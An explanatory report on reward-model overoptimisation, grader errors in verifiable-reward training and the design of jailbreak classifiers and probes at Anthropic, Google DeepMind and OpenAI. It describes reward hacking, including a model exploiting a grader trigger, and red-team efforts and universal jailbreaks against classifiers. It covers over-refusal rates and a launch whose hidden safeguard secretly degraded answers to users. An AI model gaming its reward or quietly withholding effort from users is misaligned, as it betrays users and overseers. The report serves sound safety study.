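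In the example, the worst-member rule rejects the better answer. But the scores would look the same if the unusual answer were a bad one that the first model scored too highly, and then rejecting it would be right. Suppose the unusual answer is worth 0.80 if it is good and nothing if it is bad, while the routine answer is worth 0.70. Choosing the routine answer loses 0.10 when the unusual one is good and gains 0.70 when it is bad. The worst-member rule is therefore better on average if more than one in eight unusual answers with such scores is bad.

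That share depends on how hard the system is optimising. Bukharin and colleagues compared the disagreement between two reward models with scores from a gold reward model. For ordinary answers, the correlation was −0.05, so disagreement was almost unrelated to quality and penalising it would mostly add noise. For answers from the attacking model, the correlation was −0.70. Pessimism is therefore likely to help most late in training, once the main model has begun to find answers that the reward models score too highly.

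### What ensembles achieved

Coste and colleagues tested ensembles of five small reward models, using a larger one as the gold judge. In half of their experiments, they made a quarter of the training labels wrong to roughly match how often human annotators disagree. When the system picked the best of up to 12,500 answers, ensembles improved the final quality by about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones, compared with the average single reward model. With noisy labels, averaging the ensemble's scores still led to overoptimisation, but the two pessimistic rules did not.

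In reinforcement learning, the pessimistic rules alone reduced overoptimisation but didn't eliminate it. Coste and colleagues eliminated it by adding a small penalty when the main model drifted from its starting behaviour, with no notable loss of quality. With a single reward model, they needed a penalty 20 times as large, and quality suffered considerably. The penalty discourages every change in behaviour, including good ones, so pessimistic scoring let the main model learn more by keeping the penalty small.

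Eisenstein and colleagues, who used human preference data, were less optimistic. The plain mean was usually the best rule or close to it, and the worst-member rule did worse than the others overall. The more conservative rules did slightly better only with smaller reward models on one summarisation task. Variety among the models mattered more than the choice of rule. On the summarisation task, summaries chosen by a single reward model beat the original system's 85.3% of the time. This rose to 87.3% for an ensemble whose members shared their pretraining, and to 90% for one whose members were pretrained separately.

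No rule for combining scores can correct a mistake that all the reward models share. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained an assistant to be helpful, the share of its answers written as lists rose from about 8%, the rate in the human preference data, to roughly 50%. Summaries from a model trained for overall quality doubled in length. In both cases every reward model scored the change favourably, so there was no disagreement to penalise. Bukharin and colleagues' attacks also miss shared mistakes, because they find only answers that a second reward model scores badly.

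The two studies used different judges, which probably explains part of the conflict. Coste and colleagues trained their reward models on labels from the gold model, so the reward models' errors came mainly from small size, noisy labels and limited data. Human preferences also contain misleading patterns, such as a slight liking for longer summaries, which every member of an ensemble can learn.

### The price of running several models

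Suppose all the models are the same size, and passing an answer through one of them takes one unit of computing. With one reward model, training might take six units per answer: one to write it, one to measure drift from the starting model, one to score it and three to update the main model. Using five reward models raises the total to ten units, or 67% more, and requires five times as much memory for the scorers. Pretraining each reward model separately, as Eisenstein and colleagues did for their best ensembles, is likely to take far more computing than running them. Coste and colleagues found little benefit from using more than four or five models.

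Most ensemble designs that need less computing share parts between the reward models. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) uses one language model with several small scoring layers on top and takes the lowest of their scores. Another design gives each member its own small set of added weights, known as LoRA. According to *UMM-RM* (2025), earlier work found LoRA ensembles more effective against reward hacking than separate scoring layers. Sharing more of the model saves more computing but increases the chance that the members make the same mistakes.

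Merging combines several reward models into one, for example by averaging their parameters. UMM-RM splits a reward model into several expert parts and later merges them. A merged model takes no more compute to run than a single reward model. It may keep some of the benefit of averaging, but it gives only one score, so the developer can no longer see where the original models disagreed.

A single model can also estimate its own uncertainty. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) proposes an estimate that takes little compute and works with any trained reward model. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) argues that a reward model should output a distribution of possible scores, which a formula then converts into the single reward used in training. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct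 Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) adapts the worst-member rule to a method that trains the main model on preference pairs without a separate reward model.

### Strict graders and correct answers

For mathematics and programming, developers often replace the reward model with a grader that compares the final answer with a known solution or runs the code against tests. This is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. An answer usually earns a reward of 1 if the grader accepts it and 0 if not. A strict grader is hard to fool but may reject correct answers, for instance if it fails to match 1/2 with 0.5. Studies of graders usually call this kind of wrong rejection a false negative.

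A common training algorithm, GRPO, writes a group of answers to each question and compares each answer's reward with the group's average:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. Suppose two of eight answers are correct. With a perfect grader, each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. If the grader rejects one of the correct answers, that answer's advantage becomes −0.38, so training makes a correct answer less likely. If it rejects both, all eight rewards are 0 and the model learns nothing from the question.

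Rejecting correct answers does the most harm on hard questions. If each answer has a 20% chance of being correct, 17% of groups of eight answers contain no correct ones. With a grader that rejects 40% of correct answers at random, the share of groups in which no correct answer is accepted rises to 36%.

*TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured this in practice by having two language models recheck 226,000 answers that a widely used rule-based grader had rejected. Of these, 38.5% were correct. (Calculating the share of correct answers that the grader rejects would also require a count of the correct answers it accepted.) The usual causes of these wrong rejections were ordinary words in the answer, formatting, and differences in notation. Early in a training run, the grader found no correct answer for 50% of questions, but only about 35% actually had none.

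The proposed remedy, TinyV, is a language model with 1.5 billion parameters that rechecks only the answers the rule-based grader rejects. It added about 6% overhead to training. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B after training with and without TinyV.

| Test | Rule-based grader | With TinyV |
|---|---|---|
| HardVerify-Math | 58.6% | 68.7% |
| MATH | 72.4% | 73.4% |
| AMC | 44.6% | 43.4% |
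| Olympiad Bench | 31.7% | 32.4% |
| Average | 51.8% | 54.5% |

Nearly all the gain comes from HardVerify-Math, which Xu and colleagues built from questions whose answers are hard to grade. The average score on the other three tests rose by only 0.2 points, or by 1.6 for a second model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The training questions were also ones on which the rule-based grader had made mistakes. So wrong rejections clearly hurt learning on hard-to-grade questions, but their effect on ordinary mathematics seems much smaller.

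### When a lenient grader is worse

A single number describes how much a grader's random errors weaken the training signal:

J = 1 − wrong acceptance rate − wrong rejection rate

J is the difference between the average reward for a correct answer and the average reward for a wrong one. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) predicts that a model learns when J is positive, drifts when it is zero and gets worse when it is negative. Its experiments on programming tasks confirm the boundary at zero. The error rates below come from Gupta and Joshi, who collected them from studies with different test sets.

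| Grader | Wrong acceptances | Wrong rejections | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker | 0% | 10.4% | 0.90 |
| AceMath-7B-RM, a strict reward model | 2.0% | 39.2% | 0.59 |
| Language model as judge | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 |

The second and third graders have similar values of J, but the third is riskier. Even when errors are random, wrong acceptances seem to do more harm than wrong rejections. In the *Rate or Fate?* experiments with J at 0.3, models scored 16.0 when most errors were wrong rejections and 14.6 when most were wrong acceptances, compared with 20.8 with an error-free grader.

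The difference is much larger when the main model can learn to cause the error. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment on arithmetic tasks in which the grader accepted any answer containing the word "python". The trained model's accuracy was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% for a model trained with a correct grader. When a trigger phrase worked only half the time, the model didn't learn to exploit it. In another study, a strict rule-based grader limited the main model's final accuracy. Training against a more flexible judge model went well until about step 450, when the rewards stopped tracking correct answers.

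Random errors do less damage. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), Gupta and Joshi flipped the results of programming tests during training. They report that the best result stayed within 2 points of the error-free run when the flips affected up to 15% of whole groups, but flipping 10% of individual answers lowered it by 3 to 5 points.

Lenient grading can also be fairly harmless if the main model doesn't learn to exploit it. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) compared training with programming tests that accept some wrong code to training with stricter tests. Gupta and Joshi report that the lenient tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 points but changed accuracy on new problems by only 0.2. The wrong code that passed was task-specific, and the model didn't produce more of it as training went on. A developer can't count on this, since a stronger model or a longer run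 might find a more general trick.

Many wrong rejections provide no protection. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which four configurations of common mathematics graders accepted between 54% and 95% of answers that were mathematically identical to the reference. Fixing the software in such cases would improve learning without making the grader easier to fool. TinyV is less clearly safe, because it adds a second grader that the main model could exploit, and that grader is a small language model of the kind that empty phrases often fool. The models trained with TinyV still improved on the tests, so they apparently didn't find a serious weakness in it.

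### Bland outputs, slow learning and final quality

There is little evidence that a pessimistic reward makes writing more conventional, though one would expect it to, since it favours answers that all the reward models score highly. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained a system to write factually accurate summaries, the summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers, presumably because a vague summary makes fewer claims that could be wrong. This happened with individual reward models as well as with the plain mean of an ensemble. The blandness came from rewarding accuracy alone, and a penalty for disagreement would not have prevented it. Coste and colleagues' gains in quality don't rule out a loss of variety either, because a gold reward model that scores each answer separately would not detect that the answers had all become alike.

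The evidence is better that strictness slows learning, especially where the model has most to learn. Gupta and Joshi cite a grader that had no reference answers and wrongly rejected 49% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems, but only 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. Rechecking rejected answers makes most sense on hard problems, where correct answers are rare and each wrong rejection removes much of the training signal.

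A conservative reward raises final quality when the run would otherwise collapse or the developer would have to stop it early. Those outcomes are more likely with long training, thousands of candidate answers or noisy labels. A conservative reward helps less when the run is short, or when the developer can regularly compare outputs with human judgments and stop at the peak. In those cases, the small improvement in peak quality that Bukharin and colleagues got with three times the computing is a fair indication of the benefit to expect.

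Caution in one stage of training doesn't necessarily carry over to the next. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) studied reasoning models that first learned from a fixed dataset, with a penalty that kept them close to their starting behaviour, and then continued training on their own answers. A stronger penalty in the first stage increased reward hacking in the second, though developers would normally expect it to make that stage safer. The paper attributes the increase to answers unlike those the reward models had learned from.

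## How jailbreak classifiers came to refuse less and cost less to run

Anthropic has published refusal rates and computing overhead for several versions of its Constitutional Classifiers. The prototype refused nearly half of all traffic, and its classifiers were as large as the model they protected. By January 2026, the company had a version that refused about one query in 2,000 and added roughly 1% to the computation needed to run a large model. Most of this improvement is real, but some of it comes from narrower rules and comparing figures that measure different things.

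### A prototype that refused 44% of traffic

Sharma and colleagues wanted to know whether classifiers could stop universal jailbreaks at all, so they made the prototype very strict. Two fine-tuned copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet guarded an ordinary copy, one checking requests and the other checking answers. About 183 people seriously tried to break the system, for a reward of up to $15,000 if a single jailbreak got it to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They spent an estimated 3,200 to 7,400 hours and submitted 113 reports. None of the reported jailbreaks got answers to all ten questions, even though an answer needed only half the detail that an unguarded model would give.

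The prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot service, and nearly all of these refusals must have been false positives. A classifier that blocks this much is bound to be hard to jailbreak, so the prototype's success is weak evidence that a practical classifier would also resist jailbreaks.

Sharma and colleagues then built a second system under the same kind of rules, using better training methods and a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. It refused about 1.74% of Claude.ai traffic. On a sample of the testers' prompts, it let through a smaller share than the prototype, which had let through 0.5%. The testers wrote those prompts to attack the prototype and never tried to break the new system, so it may be less robust than this result suggests.

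### The 0.38-point increase

The best-known figure comes from a third system, designed to block only help with chemical weapons. It raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations, in a random sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations. Part of the drop from 44% to this figure comes from giving the classifiers less to block, so the drop from 44% to 1.74% is a fairer measure of what better training and calibration achieved.

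According to Anthropic's announcement of the results, the 0.38-point increase was not statistically significant. The test compared two refusal rates, and both include refusals by the main model, which add random variation. The true increase was still almost certainly above zero, because a classifier can only add to those refusals. If the classifiers caused all 19 extra refusals, the 95% interval runs from about 0.23% to 0.59%.

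The effect on chemistry was much larger than the average. Sharma and colleagues collected 1,000 WildChat conversations about chemistry and found that the classifiers blocked 3.4% of them, on top of the 3.6% that the main model refused by itself. That increase in refusals is about nine times the increase on general traffic. The classifiers flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU but 26% of those in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, so they might have hindered research chemists much more than students.

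In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with classifiers for chemical weapons. The system withstood the attacks for five days. By the end of the week, four participants had obtained detailed answers to all eight questions, and Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak. The participants could use an automated grader to check whether each answer was detailed enough, which a real attacker couldn't do. Still, their attacks took about 3,700 hours in total, which is within the range of effort that the prototype had withstood. The questions and participants were different, but the result is consistent with the suspicion that the prototype's refusals accounted for some of its robustness.

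### What lowered the refusals

Sharma and colleagues changed several things at once, so it is unclear how much each contributed. One change was to write much more detailed rules about permitted content. The harmless half of the chemical-weapons constitution lists dozens of acceptable chemistry topics, such as fireworks, water purification and the chemistry of baking. It also lists ordinary tasks unrelated to chemistry, and even harmful ones such as phishing and counterfeiting. A chemical-weapons classifier should let those through because other safeguards are meant to stop them.

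The training examples written from this list show the classifier where the boundary between harmful and harmless text lies, which a random collection of harmless text would rarely do. Including them improved robustness by more than 40%, which allowed a higher threshold and fewer refusals. Leaving out any one of the three topic groups made the classifiers worse. In early experiments, the researchers also reduced false positives by finding topics that one version refused too often, adding them to the harmless rules and retraining.

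The training data also included ordinary harmless requests and answers, which Anthropic got from contractors rather than from its customers' conversations. Attacks written by a language model had helped the prototype, but Sharma and colleagues left them out of the chemical-weapons system. The supposedly harmless examples among them were too close to the forbidden topics, which made harmful and harmless requests harder to tell apart.

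They also started from a version of Haiku that had not yet been trained as an assistant. Assistant training had apparently led the ordinary version to treat a broader range of content as harmful, possibly including any discussion of explosives, and that made it a worse classifier for this narrow task.

The last step was to set the thresholds. The request classifier and the answer classifier each have one, so the researchers tried many pairs and kept the pair that caught the most jailbreaks within three limits on false positives:

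- at most 0.5 percentage points of extra refusals on WildChat conversations with several turns
- at most 5% of single-turn WildChat requests
- at most 5 percentage points of extra refusals on OR-Bench

This reversed the prototype's priorities. The limits on false positives came first, and the system was as robust as those limits allowed.

### Where the 23.7% came from

The 2025 system also added 23.7% to the cost of running the guarded model. Sharma and colleagues estimated this from 1,000 exchanges on Claude.ai, in which requests averaged 19,323 tokens, including the earlier conversation, and answers averaged 607.

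If computing is proportional to Anthropic's prices at the time, the guarded model takes roughly one unit to read a token and five to write one, and a classifier takes roughly 0.27 units to read one. With 19,323 input tokens and 607 output tokens per exchange, the guarded model uses 19,323 + 5 × 607 = 22,358 units. The classifiers read 19,930 tokens between them, which adds 0.27 × 19,930 = 5,381 units, or about 24%. Two classifiers the size of the guarded model, like the prototype's, would add 89%.

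About 97% of the classifiers' computation in this example goes to processing the request, which the guarded model has to process anyway. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues tried to avoid this duplication in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025) by using activations the guarded model had already computed. They either trained a linear probe on those activations or retrained only the model's last layer as a classifier.

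On prompts about biological weapons, the retrained layer did slightly better than a separate classifier with an overhead of 25%. The best probes performed between the levels of separate classifiers with overheads of 2% and 9%. Anthropic keeps the true overheads of the two methods confidential, but the paper gives illustrative figures of about 4% for the retrained layer and 0.1% for a probe. However, the human attackers whose prompts were used had been trying to fool other classifiers, so a probe might do worse against someone trying to fool it.

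### The exchange classifier

Cunningham and colleagues began their 2026 system by fixing a weakness in the older one. The fix required more computing, which they then looked for ways to reduce. The older answer classifier had no access to the user's request, and some answers look harmless without it. An exchange classifier processes the request first, then uses it as context to check the answer as the model writes it.

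This single classifier replaced the two old ones. It was a fine-tuned Claude 3.5 Haiku, a larger model than the old answer classifier, so the new design used 50% more computing. The researchers needed no new training method because their existing request classifier already worked well on whole exchanges.

### The cascade

In the next version, a cheap classifier screens every exchange and passes the suspicious ones to an expensive classifier. Only the expensive one can block anything, so a false alarm at the first stage uses some computing without affecting the user. The first classifier cost about a third as much to run as the second, and it escalated about 10% of exchanges. If the second classifier costs 1 unit per exchange, the average cost is:

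1/3 + 10% × 1 = 0.433

The first stage accounts for 0.333 of this, or 77%. Halving the number of escalated exchanges would therefore save only another 12%, while eliminating the first stage's overhead would save 77%.

By this arithmetic, the cascade costs 2.3 times less than running the second classifier on everything. Cunningham and colleagues report a larger saving, a factor of 5.4 compared with the single exchange classifier. But a factor of 3 came from the updated second-stage classifier, which was based on Claude Haiku 4.5 and ran more efficiently. (Multiplying 3 by 2.3 gives 6.9 instead of 5.4, so the published figures are probably rounded.)

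An attacker who fools the first classifier in a cascade never reaches the second. To guard against this, the researchers set the first classifier's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks in their internal test data.

### The probe

The final system uses a linear probe as its first stage. The probe multiplies each of the guarded model's activations by a learned weight and adds up the results to give a score after every token. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on every layer of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, would need about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, over 20,000 times as many.

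The researchers smooth the probe's scores to prevent false alarms from single tokens. During training, they average the scores of the latest 16 tokens. Suppose positive scores mean harmful and negative scores mean harmless. If one token scores 8 after 15 tokens that each score −4, the average is −3.25, so there is no flag. Sixteen tokens in a row that each score 2 would trigger one. In use, the system keeps a running average that gives more weight to recent tokens, because this requires storing only one number.

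They also changed the training loss. Each training example has a single label for the whole exchange, but a harmful answer often starts with harmless sentences. Ordinary training would penalise the probe for scoring those sentences as harmless, and so teach it to be suspicious of ordinary openings. The new loss gives each position a weight that grows exponentially with its score:

weight = e^score / (sum of e^score over all positions)

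If the smoothed scores at three positions are −4, −4 and 2, the last position gets 99.5% of the weight. The table shows how this weighting changes the loss, which measures how strongly training will correct the probe.

| True label of the exchange | Loss with equal weights | Loss with the new weights |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 2.72 | 0.15 |
| Harmless | 0.72 | 2.12 |

If the exchange is harmful, the probe was right to give low scores during the harmless opening and high scores later, and the new weights add almost no penalty. The same scores on a harmless exchange would have blocked a legitimate user, so the new weights roughly triple the penalty. The loss therefore directly discourages mistakes that cause refusals.

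Smoothing and weighting worked better together than either did alone. In a test on about 7,000 stored jailbreak attempts, when the probe and the Haiku 4.5 classifier each refused 0.1% of WildChat, the probe let through about 1.4% of the attempts, almost as few as the classifier. But the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests, so using it alone would have meant more refusals for scientists.

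### The final score

When the probe's score is high enough, the system sends the exchange to a classifier based on Haiku 4.5 and combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × classifier

Suppose the system blocks anything with a final score above 0, the probe gives an exchange 4, and the classifier gives it −6. The final score is 0.55 × 4 + 0.45 × (−6) = −0.5, so the system lets the answer continue. A strongly negative classifier score can therefore outweigh a false alarm from the probe, whereas any layer in Alotaibi and Ahmed's stack could block a request by itself.

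Combining two classifiers' scores helps most when they make different mistakes. On the stored jailbreak attempts, the probe's scores correlated less with the Haiku classifier's than another separate classifier's scores did. The probe and the Haiku classifier together also caught more attacks than two separate classifiers, which took more computing power to run.

The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic. Since the probe adds almost no computation, the average compute is about 0.055 units on the scale used for the cascade, down from 0.433. This 7.9-fold reduction agrees with the eightfold saving that Cunningham and colleagues report.

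### Comparing the four systems

| System | Computing used, relative to the older design | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The 3.5% is relative to the cost of the older safeguard, not the cost of the guarded model. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the overhead at roughly 1% if the system were applied to traffic from Claude Opus 4, a large and expensive model. On a cheaper model, the same safeguard would be a larger share of the total cost.

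Anthropic also describes the 0.050% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the original classifiers. The 87% is relative to the 0.38% rate from 2025, whereas the table gives 0.073% for the older design. The 0.38% and 0.073% rates both describe systems with separate request and answer classifiers, but the systems differed and so did the measurements.

| | 0.38% | 0.073% |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden content | Chemical weapons | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons |
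| Limit on false positives | 0.5 points extra on multi-turn WildChat, 5% on single-turn | 0.1% of WildChat |
| What the figure measures | Extra refusals in 5,000 conversations | Refusals in the first week after deployment |

The system with the broader rules refused less, probably because its developers set a much tighter limit on false positives. The different units may also explain part of the difference, since the 0.38% is a share of conversations and the 0.050% is a share of queries.

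The final system's refusal rate is only about a third lower than 0.073%, and it is higher than the 0.036% of the cascade without a probe. Most of the fall in refusals had therefore happened before Anthropic adopted the cascade and the probe, which mainly cut computing. Even these comparisons are rough, because the systems guarded different models. The final system's rate comes from a month in which it scored Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic in the background.

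### One serious failure in 198,000 attempts

Cunningham and colleagues also report that the final system was the most robust of the four. They paid outsiders to attack each system and counted a serious failure whenever a single strategy got answers to more than five of eight weapons questions, with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. The intervals below assume that attempts are independent.

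| System | Serious failures | Attempts | Failures per million attempts | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 10 to 32 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 1 to 32 |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 3 to 21 |
| Probe, then both | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.1 to 28 |

The final system has the lowest failure rate, but its interval includes the rates of all the others. If it were only as robust as the separate classifiers, a result at least this favourable would occur about 15% of the time. The evidence for exchange classifiers in general is stronger. The three systems that use them had 8 failures in 993,000 attempts. If they were no better than the older design, a gap this large would occur about 4% of the time.

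The true uncertainty is larger, because attempts aren't independent. One skilled person may send thousands of similar prompts, so the number of people who tried seriously probably matters more than the number of prompts. Anthropic also changed the contest rules for the last two systems, raising the top reward to $35,000, replacing half of the questions, and giving testers sample questions with the marking criteria. Those changes should have made failures easier to find, which counts in favour of the newer systems.

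Nobody in the paid programme found a way to get all eight answers from the cascade in the detail the researchers required. Experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and substantial effort. Testers spent about 1,700 hours on the final system without finding a universal jailbreak, but that is less than half the time the public spent on the 2025 demonstration. These results are consistent with Anthropic having made its safeguard run on far less computing without weakening it, but they are too limited to show that it became stronger.

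### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

Google DeepMind found similar savings on a harder problem, detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. These are difficult to separate from harmless requests because people who defend computer systems ask many of the same questions as people who attack them. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes that read the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash, and compared them with Gemini models that were only instructed to classify each prompt.

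| Classifier | Ordinary prompts flagged | Harmless security questions flagged | Harmful requests missed | Harmful requests in very long prompts missed | Disguised harmful requests missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 14.1% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 20.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2% | 6.7% | 16.0% | 13.4% | 33.9% |
| Simple probe that averages over the prompt | 1.1% | 11.4% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 47.6% |
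| Main probe in the study | 0.7% | 6.7% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 42.5% |

The simple probe missed almost every harmful request in very long prompts because it averaged over hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens, so the few harmful ones barely affected the result. The main probe averages over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest average, which is similar to Anthropic's smoothing. Training an ordinary probe on very long prompts also fixed the problem, but it made training 22 times as expensive.

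Running the main probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as running the language models. Compared with Flash, it flagged fewer harmless security questions but more than twice as many ordinary prompts, and it missed twice as many disguised requests. Kramár and colleagues say their methods don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

The best results came from a cascade in which the probe decides the clear cases, whether harmful or harmless, and sends the uncertain ones to Flash. With about 8% of prompts going to Flash, the cascade had a lower error rate than either model alone, on a measure that weights some errors more heavily. A cascade could also beat Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost. The error bars overlap for most of these comparisons, so the saving is much better established than the gain in accuracy.

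Google's weighted measure counts the false positive rate on ordinary prompts ten times as heavily as the miss rate. A single missed attack can still count for more than a single false positive, because ordinary prompts are far more common than harmful ones. If one prompt in 10,000 is harmful, these weights imply that a miss is about 1,000 times as bad as a false positive.

Google has since used what it learned to deploy probes in Gemini products. The false positive rates in the table are several times higher than Anthropic's 0.05%, but they come from test prompts in a different field and don't predict how often Gemini refuses users.

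### OpenAI's monitors

OpenAI also uses two stages for biology. According to Cunningham and colleagues, a fast classifier first decides only whether the content is about biology, and a second classifier that needs more computing then examines what the first passes on. The amount of computing therefore depends on how much of the traffic is about biology, including homework and medical questions, whereas Anthropic's first stage tries to escalate only what looks like misuse. A topic filter may be harder to fool, since an attacker has to hide that the request is about biology, but it sends nearly everything a biologist asks to the second stage. OpenAI says that its monitors block responses that look unsafe and trigger an automated review, with human reviewers where needed, so the system also takes staff time.

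OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that, with GPT-5.6, the company introduced safeguards that read the model's internal activations, as probes do, to detect cyber misuse. OpenAI expected the safeguards on its next model, GPT-6 Astra, to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wanted. They can slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including long agent tasks and work with no obvious connection to security.

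Astra has a second kind of monitor, which checks the model's reasoning and actions for unauthorised actions by the model rather than misuse by its users. When it pauses a task in ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the user may be able to review the action and continue, but a task running through the API stops. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), this monitoring covers all external use in which the model can operate tools, "with significant compute cost". This is a much broader task than recognising questions about weapons, so Anthropic's figure of 1% is no guide to how much computing it needs.

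## What happened when a leading model launched with deliberately broad classifiers

Anthropic's published Constitutional Classifiers guard against a fairly narrow set of questions about weapons. In June 2026 the company released a model with much broader classifiers and said at launch that they would also catch harmless requests. Over the next five months, Anthropic revised them several times, mostly to let more requests through.

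### The launch on June 9

Anthropic released one new model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 was for general use, while Claude Mythos 5 had some safeguards removed and was for a small group of vetted partners that defend important software. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the classifiers added to Fable 5 looked for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, distillation (copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers), and work on building frontier AI models.

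When a classifier flagged a request in one of the first three categories, the system sent it to Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's next most capable model, and notified the user. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. The biology and chemistry classifier was especially broad and sent most requests on those subjects to Opus.

Earlier Claude models had blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. Anthropic was no longer sure this was enough, partly because it worried about well-resourced attackers who want help with risky research rather than instructions for making a weapon.

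Anthropic's tests gave it some reason to worry. In one exercise, six teams that paired biologists with AI specialists used Mythos 5 to plan a defence of rice against an engineered disease. Two of the three teams of general biologists outscored all three teams that included plant-disease specialists. Six teams are too few to prove much, but the result fits Anthropic's judgment that Mythos 5 fell short of replacing world-class experts in developing new weapons, though less clearly than any earlier model had.

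The other reason, Anthropic says, was that waiting for a more precise biology classifier would have delayed the general release by weeks or months.

The fallback was automatic in Anthropic's own apps. Developers who used the Messages API, the interface for building other products, got a refusal with a stated reason unless they had set up a fallback themselves. Without one, a false positive could leave their users with no answer instead of a slightly weaker one.

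The evidence that the cyber safeguards were robust was good but limited. Participants in an outside bug bounty found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours, though the public had spent about 3,700 hours on Anthropic's 2025 demonstration before somebody found one. The UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief test. Another outside tester sent Fable 5 single-message requests for help with cyberattacks, and the model complied with none of them, even when the tester added any of 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques.

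### How the safety margin works

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) sorts cybersecurity requests by how dangerous they look. The classifiers are meant to block clearly harmful requests, such as building a chain of software exploits, and ambiguous ones, such as finding vulnerabilities, which both attackers and defenders do. They also block some requests that are probably harmless, which make up the safety margin. Anthropic made this margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

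A margin helps a classifier catch jailbreaks. Suppose a classifier scores requests from 0 to 100, every harmful request scores at least 80 when stated plainly, and a disguise can lower the score by up to 25 points. Many disguised requests get through if the threshold is 80. Lowering it to 55 stops them all, but also blocks every harmless request that scores between 55 and 80. TRADES creates a similar margin by retraining the classifier, whereas lowering the threshold creates one immediately but blocks more harmless requests.

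A margin also makes some successful jailbreaks less serious. Anthropic argues that many of them are narrow and unlock only material within the margin, which is probably harmless. It considers every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by the end of June to be a minor one of this kind.

The margin works only if disguising a harmful request lowers its score by a limited amount. If a disguise makes the request look like ordinary coursework, the score falls below the margin and the classifier doesn't block it. Anthropic illustrates the margin with diagrams rather than rates, so outsiders can't judge how much protection a given number of false positives provides.

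### Hidden safeguards and their reversal

At first, when a request seemed to be about building frontier language models, the safeguards on AI development deliberately made Fable 5's answer less useful without telling the user. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes the original description, which referred to interventions that "limit Claude's effectiveness". Anthropic said it was concerned that the model would speed up other developers who might not have comparable safeguards.

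*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the company disclosed this in one paragraph of a 319-page document and estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic. AI researchers found the paragraph within hours and objected strongly, including some who usually side with Anthropic on safety. They mainly argued that a tool should either do what a user asks or tell the user that it won't. Jeremy Howard, head of the research group Fast AI, added that Anthropic would still be using its best model for the same kind of research.

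Anthropic apologised and reversed the policy the day after launch. Flagged requests would visibly go to Opus 4.8, as in the other categories. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, quotes the company's explanation that users can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, and making it robust takes time. The company said a hidden safeguard can have a narrower target, which allowed a quick release "with very few false positives". A spokesperson told Goldman that users might see more false positives as the company refined the classifiers.

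The technical argument for hiding the safeguard is sound, though limited. An attacker who sees a fallback knows the attempt has failed and can keep rewording it until it succeeds, much as Ziegler and colleagues' contractors did while watching the classifier's score. A classifier needs a wide margin to withstand that kind of search. If the safeguard is hidden, the attacker can't easily tell whether a poor answer came from the safeguard or from a hard question.

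But the argument is based only on the number of false positives, and some do more damage than others. A user who is sent to Opus 4.8 knows it and can rephrase the question or look elsewhere. A researcher who gets a secretly weakened answer may spend weeks building on it. If a hidden false positive does 20 times as much damage as a visible one, the visible safeguard is better even if it produces ten times as many false positives. The secrecy was also incomplete, since anyone who had read the document knew to compare Fable 5's answers with another model's.

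### Suspension and a stricter classifier

On June 12 the US government applied export controls to both models after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way past Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. The order barred foreign nationals, even those inside the United States, from accessing the models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

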